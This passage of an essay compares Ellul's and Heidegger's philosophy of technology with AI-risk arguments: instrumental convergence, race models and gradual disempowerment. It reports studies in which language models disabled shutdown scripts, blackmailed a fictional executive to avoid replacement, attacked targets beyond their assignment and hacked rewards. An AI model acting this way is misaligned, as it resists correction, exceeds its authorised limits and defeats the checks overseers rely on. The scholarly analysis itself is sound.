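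Autonomy, the last characteristic, results from the other five. Ellul thinks that technical change drives economic and political change, and that the reverse only appears to happen. The New Atlantis calls automation in industry and the armed forces his clearest example. Ellul argues that people adopted it because it had become possible, and found economic and political reasons afterwards. He also thinks technique is autonomous from morality. People judge technical matters by technical standards and treat other objections as irrelevant, and eventually they call something good because it is efficient. The philosopher Nolen Gertz, writing in the magazine Commonweal in 2023, sees this in Hollywood, where a "good" screenwriter is increasingly one who turns out profitable work efficiently.

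### Winner's restatement

The American political theorist Langdon Winner restated the thesis with less of Ellul's sweeping language. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he replaces the usual question, "Who governs?", with "What governs?" He asks whether certain requirements govern an advanced technological society regardless of who holds power (passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*).

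Winner's main concept is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to match the available technical means, as an excerpt published by Mars Hill Audio explains. Standardised school tests, which The New Atlantis discusses as an example of Ellul's technique, fit Winner's term well. Officials introduce the tests to find out what pupils have learned. Teachers then teach to the test, while publishers, legislators and data analysts build their own work around it. Eventually everyone is trying to raise scores, and few people ask what purpose schooling should serve.

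Researchers can check for reverse adaptation in a particular case, without showing that technique dominates every field, by comparing an institution's goals before and after it adopted a method. They also have to judge whether the change was a loss, because new means can give people good new purposes. For example, few people wanted to talk every week to relatives on another continent before the telephone made it possible.

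### Objections and replies

Ellul's critics often complain that he treats an abstraction as an agent. The New Atlantis reports that at the 1962 conference that discussed his essay, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong largely agreed with him but said he made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". Ellul invites the complaint with sentences such as "Technique tolerates no judgment from without". Heystee replies that Ellul doesn't mean this literally. Technique exists only in what people and their machines do, so Heystee tries to rewrite Ellul's sentences with people as their subjects.

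On that reading, only people act, but the efficient option always wins. A firm adopts a faster method because it works, its success persuades others, and those who refuse lose influence. Merton makes a similar point in his foreword to *The Technological Society*, where he says that no one wills or arranges the result. This account doesn't require technique to have intentions, just as economists can say that inflation ruined savers without attributing intentions to inflation.

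The reading does not explain why the efficient option wins, and Ellul's defenders give two explanations. *From Essentialism to Constructivism* lists Ellul among the theorists who think technology shapes a way of life and is never neutral. Feenberg, who wrote it, has criticised him for neglecting the human decisions behind technical progress. Gertz answers in Commonweal that Ellul was pessimistic because he knew people made those decisions, and made them by valuing efficiency above everything else. Merton points to rivalry, summarising Ellul as saying that democracies must adopt centralised control and propaganda as dictatorships do, or fall behind. People could escape by changing their values if Gertz is right, but if rivalry is the cause, a country that changed its values alone would lose, which makes the thesis much harder to dismiss.

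Critics also commonly accuse Ellul of fatalism. The historian Christopher Lasch complained in 1970 of his "technological determinism", and Ellul opens his last chapter by saying of technique that it is "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". But in his foreword to the American edition, which The New Atlantis quotes, he calls his account an extrapolation that events may prove false, and says things will go as he describes only if people fail to assert themselves or nothing unforeseen intervenes. He also wrote theological books about freedom and hope, which he meant readers to set against his sociology. He later proposed an "ethics of nonpower", in which people agree not to do everything they can do. Commonweal lists three ways out that he considered possible: nuclear war, an act of God, or people waking up to what they have made.

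These replies show that Ellul didn't think change was impossible, but they don't resolve the conflict between his foreword and his last chapter. He also says in the foreword that individuals' acts and ideas do not, at present, influence social, political or economic mechanisms. If so, people would have to wake up together, and he doesn't explain how they could.

A sociologist who reviewed the book objected that nobody could falsify its thesis, because it was largely true by definition. One example is automatism, the claim that technicians always pick the efficient option. Heystee explains that when someone makes a real choice, Ellul doesn't count the work as technical, so a person who picks a less efficient option is no evidence against the claim. Ellul likewise treats careless driving as a misuse of the car and so not an example of technique. The philosopher Albert Borgmann complained that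 Ellul used technology to explain everything but didn't explain technology itself.

The New Atlantis defends Ellul by comparing his concept to a map, which leaves out many details to show how places relate. A map can be useful without being a hypothesis, but Ellul also makes a factual claim when he writes that "nothing at all escapes technique today". The reading in which only people act makes it possible to test a more modest version of that claim. Investigators could fix a measure of efficiency in advance and count how often organisations knowingly keep the less efficient method. The evidence would probably be mixed. Several democracies still use juries even though they are slow and expensive, which counts against Ellul. But most criminal defendants in the United States now plead guilty instead of facing a jury, which is closer to what he would have predicted.

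Ellul's thesis may also hide who profits. He wrote in 1977 that technology, and not the capitalist, demanded the speeds that exhausted workers. But people decide how fast an assembly line runs and who collects the extra income. *Technique and Control* says that he plays down the role of companies and governments in innovation, and uses the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's work on early printing to show what he misses. Print shops were businesses with debts, so their owners kept looking for new markets. Churches, governments, scholars and radicals all used the press for their own purposes. Computers began in a similar way, when the Allied armies needed to calculate the paths of artillery shells.

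Ellul could reply that technique played much the same part in the Soviet Union as in the United States, although ownership of industry was very different in the two countries. The comparison suggests that abolishing private profit wouldn't be enough to bring technique under control. But particular groups could still have benefited in both countries, since Soviet planners and American shareholders wanted higher output and didn't work on the production line. The people who choose what to measure can define efficiency in ways that benefit them, and Ellul's account gives readers little reason to ask who they are. Winner later presented his approach as a complement to studies of how social forces shape technology, which leaves room for that question.

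### Heystee on the control people have already lost

Heystee uses Ellul to criticise Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American organisation that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. He accepts that their case about superintelligence is reasonable and says he is willing to defer to their expertise. But he argues that the loss of control they place in the future has already happened.

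Heystee thinks they make three mistakes. First, they look for a particular machine that could threaten people, which is why Bostrom discusses confining one, but nobody can confine or switch off a whole society's pursuit of efficiency. Second, they assume that people can still steer AI towards its benefits and away from its dangers. Third, and most importantly, he thinks, they imply that people control their machines today. He calls technique "out of control" but avoids the word "rogue", because a rogue machine would oppose people, whereas technique absorbs them. Schools train people to want what technique offers, and most people contribute to it willingly.

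Heystee defines something as out of control if it behaves "in a way that is counter to human interests and/or purposes" and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. He infers that technological society is out of control from the fact that nobody deliberately chose its ends. This does not establish the first condition, because something nobody planned can still serve people well enough, as the English language does.

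Heystee's distinction between "rogue" and "out of control" makes the difficulty worse. If most people want what technique gives them, it isn't acting against their purposes. Heystee could reply that they didn't choose those purposes freely, and that technique still harms their interests. But he would then need to say what those interests are, which he deliberately leaves open by referring to human ends "whatever those ends may be". Particular cases are easier to judge. A social media feed that keeps people scrolling when they would rather stop acts against their purposes. A vaccination campaign, which is just as much a product of technique, usually serves them.

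The second condition is also doubtful. Heystee expects the forces behind AI to ignore calls for a pause, and says people's ability to limit technical developments will be "marginal at best". In 1987, however, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of CFCs, chemicals that worked well in refrigerators but damaged the ozone layer. Ellul might answer that chemists were able to supply substitutes, so one technique merely replaced another. Even so, governments had imposed a goal that refrigerator makers had left out of their calculations. Heystee concedes in a footnote that society could change direction if enough individuals took a stand.

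A society organised for efficiency therefore only partly meets his definition. Its members can still try to correct it, while a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom fears would have reason to stop them. CAIS also pays more attention to the present than Heystee suggests. He cites its own report, in which CAIS observes that the drive for efficiency is likely to guide AI development even at the expense of safety. Writers on AI races and gradual disempowerment share this concern.

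These objections weaken his second criticism least. Bostrom recommends careful programming and other precautions, but someone has to be able to take them. If companies and governments can't risk slowing down, employers could still build a different machine even after their engineers learn how to build a safe one.

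## Competitive pressure and instrumental convergence compared with Ellul

Two alignment arguments sound much like Ellul's. In the argument from instrumental convergence, a machine gains power because power would help it reach almost any goal. In the argument from competitive pressure, people give up control because they expect to lose to rivals if they keep it. Only the second argument involves the rivalry that Merton saw behind Ellul's thesis, and it could hold even if no machine ever sought power.

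### Goals that most machines would share

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off. He expected any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system to improve itself, reason consistently, preserve its utility function, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He also expected it to guard against counterfeit utility, a high score without the outcome the score should measure. A chess machine would obtain this by tampering with its record of victories.

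Bostrom's 2012 list has five items: survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He argued that each raises an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many different agents would probably seek them. He considered keeping the same final goals more basic than survival, since an agent could accept being replaced by a successor that shared its goals.

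Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains such lists with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Nothing requires saws to exist, but a saw must have hard teeth if it is to cut wood. Similarly, designers who give a machine a long-term goal make certain means necessary, whether they think of those means or not. Fourie concludes that people should manage these tendencies rather than expect to eliminate them, though he notes that there is little empirical evidence about them so far.

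### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, where the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

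Suppose a machine can choose any of four states and will stay permanently in the one it chooses. One state is shutdown, and in the other three the machine keeps running in different ways. If the rewards for the four states are independent random draws from the same continuous range, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal three times in four.

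The same count works without randomness. The rewards 9, 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in six, and in the other 18 the machine does better by staying on. When Turner and colleagues write about "most" reward functions, they mean most ways of rearranging a given function's rewards among the states.

The general theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. If one set of possible outcomes contains a copy of another set, at least as many rearrangements of a reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The proof pairs these rearrangements by swapping the rewards of matching states, which turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger.

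Turner and colleagues also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state and R(*s*) is the reward for being in it. V\* is the total reward the best policy would collect from that point, and γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. E means the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can still choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

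Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. They keep the game's rules but replace its scoring with arbitrary rewards. For most of those rewards, the best policy avoids running straight into a ghost, because a live player can reach thousands of outcomes and a dead one only the "game over" screen. From this, they infer that agents following such policies would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

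Much of what the theorem covers is harmless, however. If a robot could stop anywhere in a room, then for any given spot, it would avoid stopping there under most reward functions. Optimal agents would also tend not to smash a vase straight away, since an intact vase leaves more options open, and people want the vase intact too.

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also concede that designers don't pick reward functions at random. If designers made shutdown the most rewarding state whenever someone pressed a button, the figure of three in four would not apply to their machine. Turner and colleagues answer that it may be hard to find a reward function that gives an agent no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

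### Objections and evidence from trained models

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that Turner and colleagues move from a weak idea of power to a much stronger one. An agent has power in their sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, as a student is when she keeps her options open by choosing a broad degree. To endanger humanity, an agent would have to find it worthwhile to seek enough power to disempower everyone permanently, and their theorem doesn't show that it would.

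The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a similar verdict in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He supposed that an agent's basic desires were random and used decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to favour. These were choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list and concluded that the tendencies he did find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

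*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Gallow's and Bostrom's. It proves that power is a convergent goal in several senses, some stronger than others, but that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face. The results should predict behaviour better where an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This is plausible because an agent that controlled everything could pursue almost any goal, while a small gain in power may not be worth what the agent gives up to get it. The argument is therefore more convincing for the superintelligence Bostrom imagined than for the AI systems people use today.

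Critics also doubt that the theorem applies to trained systems, because these rarely behave optimally. Turner himself argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training a system with rewards need not produce one that tries to maximise them.

Evaluators have nevertheless found behaviour that resembles items on the two lists, mostly in staged situations. In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models simple problems and warned them that their computer would shut down partway through. Some models disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. How often they did so depended heavily on the wording, and Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in its own tests. Some of these models may therefore have misjudged which instruction took priority. Anthropic reported in the same year that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed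 a fictional executive who planned to replace them.

In 2026, evaluators also saw models exceed their assignments. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a September report by The Next Web, describes an experiment by Britain's AI Security Institute with an unreleased version of an OpenAI model. With its cyber safeguards switched off, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. This fits the claim that capable systems will use extra access as a means when they can get it, but it doesn't establish that any of these models had a lasting aim of gaining power.

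Instrumental convergence also differs from Ellul's thesis in what happens to goals. The kind of machine Omohundro described protects its final goal from change, whereas in Winner's reverse adaptation, the people in an institution let their goals change to suit their methods. A school system that behaved like Omohundro's machine would have dropped standardised tests as soon as they began to distort teaching.

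### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. Every team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

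Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.7 and its rival 0.5, both know these numbers, and enmity is 0.4. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is −0.1. The rival can beat that score by setting its own safety just below 0.6. Winning this way is worth almost 0.6 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the rival cuts its safety and overtakes.

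The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.5. The rival would then have to lower its safety to just below 0.3 to win, and that win would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to it. The leader's victory is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the rival, so the rival has no reason to overtake. The leader wins the race, but with a 50% chance of disaster.

In general, the highest safety level the leader can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. If enmity rises to 1 in this example, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

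Both teams would gain from an agreement to choose full safety. The leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1, while the rival's would rise from 0.3 to 0.6. But the rival could then win by cutting its safety to just below 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.6 to almost 0.8, so the agreement has to be enforceable.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, better information about capabilities can too, because a team that knows exactly how far behind it is can tell how much safety it must give up to win.

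The model clarifies the two explanations that Ellul's defenders gave for why the efficient option wins. Gertz blamed people's values, while Merton pointed to rivalry. Both teams in the model dislike disaster equally and still cut their safety, so this can happen without a love of efficiency. But enmity, or how much a team minds losing to its rival, is also an attitude, and teams with less of it would be safer even without an agreement. The model assumes that safety always reduces speed and that the race has one winner. A company might gain by being careful if its customers pay more for a reliable product.

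### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, extended the argument from teams to the AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution by selection requires variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks thinks AI development meets all three conditions because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that bring in the most money or influence. He expects this process to favour selfish systems, such as ones that deceive people when deception helps them spread.

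One objection is that people do the selecting, and could select for obedience, much as dog breeders turned wolves into pets by choosing which animals to keep. Hendrycks replies that competition limits what companies can choose, since a company that insists on an obedient but slower system may lose its market. His argument therefore depends on competitive pressure as much as the race model does. It also describes how machines could come to seek power without instrumental convergence. If companies copy the systems that happen to gain influence, no system has to work out that power is useful.

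### Gradual disempowerment

People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because growers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it. The customers can pay because their own work is needed too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to economies, states and cultures. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well at present, partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but more because the systems need human workers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments lose a reason to look after people.

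Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to an oil-funded government, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Similarly, they argue that cultural ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without human followers.

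Remedies in one area can cause trouble in another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money when it no longer needed their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy, until many can't afford basic necessities. Warning signs could come late. In their simplified projection, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete, and workers lose their bargaining power.

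The comparison with oil states doesn't fully support the conclusion. Norway has earned a lot from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the Norwegian state still needs its people to work and pay taxes. Even so, the example suggests that the institutions a country has before its government stops needing its citizens matter. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that several gradual accounts also assume that AI progress continues without interruption. A long halt would give people time to build strong democratic institutions.

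Kulveit and colleagues, describing earlier work, quote a 2024 article on rivalry between states, which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Ellul could have written that sentence, but the January 2025 version of their paper cites neither him nor Winner, though it cites Eisenstein's history of printing and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. Its list of fields that could help ranges from economics to anthropology but omits the philosophy of technology. If separate institutions kept the two traditions apart, one would expect the same argument to appear in both without a citation, as it does here.

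### Dafoe's mechanism

Kulveit and colleagues do cite Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later led AI governance research at Oxford and then moved to Google DeepMind. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe observed that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as a term of abuse. He thought the view deserved to be taken more seriously, but needed an account of how technology could shape society when people make all the decisions.

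His answer, which he called military–economic adaptationism, is that competition pushes societies to adopt more effective technology. A country or company can choose a less effective one, but if it has serious rivals, it will eventually lose a war or its market, or copy the rivals to avoid losing. Over time, the societies that remain are those that adopted what was effective. As in Merton's reading of Ellul, nobody has to want this outcome.

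Dafoe also said when to expect it, and the most important condition is scale. Two historians can both be right when one studies a single laboratory for five years and finds people arguing, improvising and making real choices, while the other compares whole continents over two centuries and finds that most countries ended up with similar armies and factories.

The mechanism also depends on how strong the competition is. Japan's rulers let firearms fall largely out of use during more than two centuries of peace and limited foreign contact. After American warships arrived in 1853, the country rebuilt its armed forces along Western lines within a few decades.

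Dafoe's mechanism makes Ellul's thesis easier to test, because it predicts that inefficient methods will survive where rivals can't exploit them. Juries fit this prediction, since slow trials don't put a country at a military disadvantage. The agreement to cut CFCs also fits, because it bound competing producers together, so none had to give up the chemicals alone. The mechanism can also explain why Ellul found technique much the same in the Soviet Union and the United States, which were military rivals.

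Ellul would probably not have accepted Dafoe's mechanism as a complete account. He thought people had come to value efficiency for its own sake, and he found technique even in leisure and amusement, where there is no military threat. Dafoe's mechanism is easier to check because it explains less than Ellul wanted to explain.

### Agents, timing and coordination

| Question | Instrumental convergence | Competitive pressure | Gradual disempowerment | Ellul's technique |
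|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does something seek control? | Yes, a machine with a goal | No, rivals seek victory or profit | Not necessarily | No, people seek efficiency |
| When do people lose control? | In the future, perhaps suddenly | During the race | In the future, by degrees | They have largely lost it already |
| Could coordination stop it? | It could delay such machines until engineers can build safe ones | Yes, if someone can enforce it | Perhaps, if nearly every country takes part | Only if people change what they value together |

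The arguments conflict most clearly over timing. Kulveit and colleagues call a society aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, and they consider present societies fairly well aligned. Ellul would have rejected this measure because he thought technique had already shaped what people want. Kulveit and colleagues concede in a footnote that culture forms people's preferences, but they maintain that one can still ask whether a culture is good for people's welfare. Answering that requires a standard of welfare that doesn't depend on what people want, which they don't provide. Heystee needed such a standard to call technique out of control, and he doesn't provide one either.

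In Ellul's account the system needs people, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI differs from earlier technology because it could make human workers unnecessary. If they are right, people in the society Ellul described still had a protection he overlooked, since a system that depends on its workers has to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, comes closer to Ellul. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and knows better than anyone what they should eat, study or vote for. People can follow its advice or make worse decisions of their own. Krook compares them to adults under a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to decide for someone. He expects people to lose the ability to decide through lack of practice. They give up their freedom because each decision to do so looks sensible, much as Ellul's technicians adopt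 whatever they calculate to be best. The AI in this scenario does not rebel, and no rival pressures people into relying on it.

Krook treats the loss of autonomy as a harm that no benefit could outweigh, but some delegation leaves autonomy intact. A driver who follows a navigation system still chooses her destination. His warning is more serious when the machine also chooses the destination, which recalls Horkheimer's worry about people who can no longer judge ends. Unlike most writers on AI risk, Krook cites a continental philosopher, Byung-Chul Han, who wrote his doctorate on Heidegger.

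### The pauses and pledges of 2026

The AI companies' behaviour in 2026 is a small test of how much freedom rivalry leaves them. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February, and Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explains that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. The race model closely predicts this behaviour, since a leader in the model has more room for safety when its lead is larger. The model also implies that a promise with this condition gives the least protection when the race is close and the danger is greatest.

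OpenAI's decisions later in the year are evidence on the other side. In August, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In September it announced a wider pause, covering training and other uses of its most capable models with tools. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic and Google announced new models that same month, so OpenAI accepted a delay while its rivals moved ahead.

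Ellul could reply that a model that exceeds its instructions is simply a bad product, and that OpenAI rejected it for technical reasons. The same kind of reply made his thesis hard to test in the case of automatism. Dafoe's mechanism suggests a better test, whether OpenAI keeps to its pause if it falls clearly behind its competitors. A few weeks is too short a time to tell.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. On its own, Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Neither company offered to slow down on its own. Teams in the race model would behave the same way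 if they wanted an agreement but couldn't rely on their rivals. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In the two-team example, the rival would break such an agreement. Auditors could make cheating harder if they checked each company's safety work and published what they found. But the race model suggests that they could make the danger worse if they mainly revealed how capable each company's systems were.

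## Heidegger's enframing and AI risk as an engineering problem

The companies that signed the White House accord, like the theorists who modelled the race, assume that people could steer AI if they organised themselves well enough. Heidegger questioned this way of posing the problem in "The Question Concerning Technology", a lecture he gave in Munich in 1953 and published the following year. He thought the wish to control everything was itself part of the danger, so people could control their machines and still be in danger.

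### Technology as a way in which things show up

Heidegger begins with the common view that technology is a means to an end and a human activity. He accepts this as correct even for modern machines, since a radar station, though more complicated than a weather vane, is also a means. People who think of technology this way try to use it properly, and Heidegger notes that they grow keener to master it the more it "threatens to slip from human control". He objects that a correct description can miss what matters, as when someone describes a wedding ring as a small gold band without mentioning marriage.

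Heidegger then asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so he turns to Aristotle's four causes and applies them to a silver chalice. The silver, the chalice's shape, the religious rite it serves and the silversmith share responsibility for it. Together they bring into view something that wasn't there before. He calls this revealing. He connects revealing with *aletheia*, the Greek word for truth, which he translates as "unconcealment", and with *techne*, the craftsman's knowledge of how to let a thing appear. He concludes that technology is a way in which things show up for people, and only secondarily a collection of tools.

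Greek vocabulary is weak evidence about modern engineering, but an ordinary example illustrates the same point. A carpenter, a botanist and a child who likes climbing can look at the same oak and notice different things. Heidegger claims that people who live in the same period of history share a sense of what counts as real, which guides what they notice before they decide anything. Iain Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), compares this shared sense to a current that fish swim in without noticing.

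### The power plant on the Rhine

In Heidegger's account, people who use modern technology demand that nature supply energy they can extract and store. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy, but miners pile up coal so that its heat is available whenever a factory needs steam.

Heidegger's best-known example of enframing is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The plant needs water pressure to turn its turbines, which drive the generators that feed the grid. To its operators, the river is a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger contrasts the plant with an old wooden bridge that had joined the banks for centuries, and with "The Rhine", a hymn by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin. He imagines someone objecting that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and answers that it is one only as a sight for tour groups sent by the holiday industry.

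Heidegger calls what the river has become *Bestand*, ordinarily "stock" or "inventory", which his English translator rendered as "standing reserve". Stock has no importance of its own and is kept until someone needs it. An airliner on the runway is standing reserve because its importance lies in its readiness to carry passengers. Enframing is the way of seeing in which everything appears as standing reserve. No one invented it. Heidegger thinks people built such machines because they already saw nature as a set of forces they could calculate, and he denies that they learned enframing from the machines.

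This history is open to doubt. Medieval millers often dammed streams and held the water in ponds until they needed it, which looks much like treating a stream as a store of power. Heidegger could answer that the miller's neighbours still saw the stream in other ways, perhaps as a boundary or as holy water, whereas under enframing people stop taking the other ways seriously. His claim would then be about how far one way of seeing has spread, which is a matter of degree, though he rarely writes as if it were.

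Thomson explains enframing through two changes in how philosophers understood reality. Descartes and Kant divided the world into subjects and objects, and held that objects have only the value that subjects give them. People set out to master the objects, and later turned the same methods on themselves, so that the subject became one more thing to improve. According to Thomson, Nietzsche completed this outlook by describing the world as forces that struggle with one another only to keep the struggle going. If nothing matters in itself, all anyone can do with a thing is get more out of it. Thomson calls this drive to get the most for the least the "optimization imperative".

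Nietzsche seems unlikely to influence how a power company treats a river. Thomson replies that great philosophers don't invent these outlooks, but pick up ideas already emerging in fields such as biology and economics and state them in a form that later becomes common sense. On this account, philosophers are more like witnesses to the change than causes of it, which leaves open how much of it came from the power companies and their customers.

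### The danger and the saving power

Heidegger takes the phrases "human resources" and a clinic's "supply of patients" as signs that people are becoming stock too. He also describes a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works, whether or not he knows it, for a timber industry that supplies cellulose to paper mills. Their paper goes to the newspapers and magazines that shape public opinion.

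Meanwhile, people imagine themselves as lords of the earth, because everything they meet seems to be something they have arranged. For Heidegger, the greatest danger is that people could become stock while believing themselves in charge, and could lose the ability to see anything in another way. He says the threat has already affected what people are, so it does not come mainly from "potentially lethal machines".

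He then quotes two lines in which Hölderlin says that where there is danger, what saves also grows. Heidegger argues that enframing is still a way of revealing, and that things can show up only to someone. A person who notices that the river appears *as* a power supply can see that it might appear otherwise, and that they have a part in revealing it. This recognition is the saving power. Heidegger thinks people can't end enframing by deciding to, but can prepare for a change by reflecting on it. He looks to art in particular because the Greeks also called it *techne*. In Thomson's example, Michelangelo brings a particular piece of marble into its own by carving *David* from it, and so comes into his own as a sculptor. Someone who saw the marble as stock would ask how many statues it could yield.

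### A perfectly controlled AI

Suppose a hospital group lets an AI run its wards. The AI deceives no one, seeks no power, stops when a manager tells it to and does what the managers intend. It predicts how long each patient will need a bed, sends nurses where they will help most, and discharges each patient as soon as someone else would benefit more from the bed. Patients recover faster. None of the failures that worry Bostrom or Omohundro has occurred. But if everyone in the building, including the patients, has come to see a sick person as a temporary use of a bed, Heidegger would say that the danger has arrived. The AI's reliability may even have helped bring this about, because nothing goes wrong that would make people stop and look at what they are doing.

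The case differs from Krook's, in which people follow a wise machine until they can no longer decide for themselves. The hospital's managers make every important decision, but Heidegger would worry about how the patients appear to them when they decide.

Thomson describes the "happy enframer" as someone who expects more optimisation to solve the problems of optimisation. He warns that people could enjoy improving themselves so much that they no longer sensed any loss. This makes the danger difficult to detect, because the satisfaction of a hospital's patients, for example, would be no evidence against it. A Heideggerian needs a way to tell a person who has lost something from one who is simply well looked after. One possible test is whether the hospital's staff can still recognise a reason to do something that worsens the figures, such as letting a dying woman keep her bed because her family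 is on its way.

On this view, giving the machine better values wouldn't help. Thomson criticises *The Age of AI*, by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, for urging people to shape the future with their values. He thinks this advice assumes that the world has no value except what people put into it, the same assumption that led to enframing. But an alignment researcher can reject that assumption. She can believe that a forest matters whether or not anyone values it, and still need a way to stop a machine from cutting it down.

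### The case for the engineering framing

A general fear that AI will escape human control is hard to work on, so engineers make progress by splitting it into faults they can produce, measure and repair. Dario Amodei (then at Google), Chris Olah and colleagues did this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and thought researchers could discuss these without invoking extreme scenarios. They named five problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot.

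| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it no longer sees any mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody has time to check every item |
| Safe exploration | Experiment with a wet mop on an electrical socket |
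| Distributional shift | Use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

If the robot's score rewards only speed, it has no reason to go round the vase. One of the remedies Amodei and his colleagues discuss is to subtract a penalty for changing the room:

score = task reward − λ × change

Here "change" measures how much the room differs from how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Suppose the direct route earns 10 points and the detour 8. If a broken vase counts as a change of 1 and λ is 3, the direct route scores 7, so the robot takes the detour. The comparison is with doing nothing because a robot that had to keep the room exactly as it found it might try to stop people from moving the furniture. Researchers who disagree about how to measure change can build the robot both ways and compare the results.

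Later in 2016, OpenAI reported a real case of reward hacking in a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. Its program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. The boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players. The program had the same kind of fault as the superintelligence in Bostrom's story, but the researchers could study it safely.

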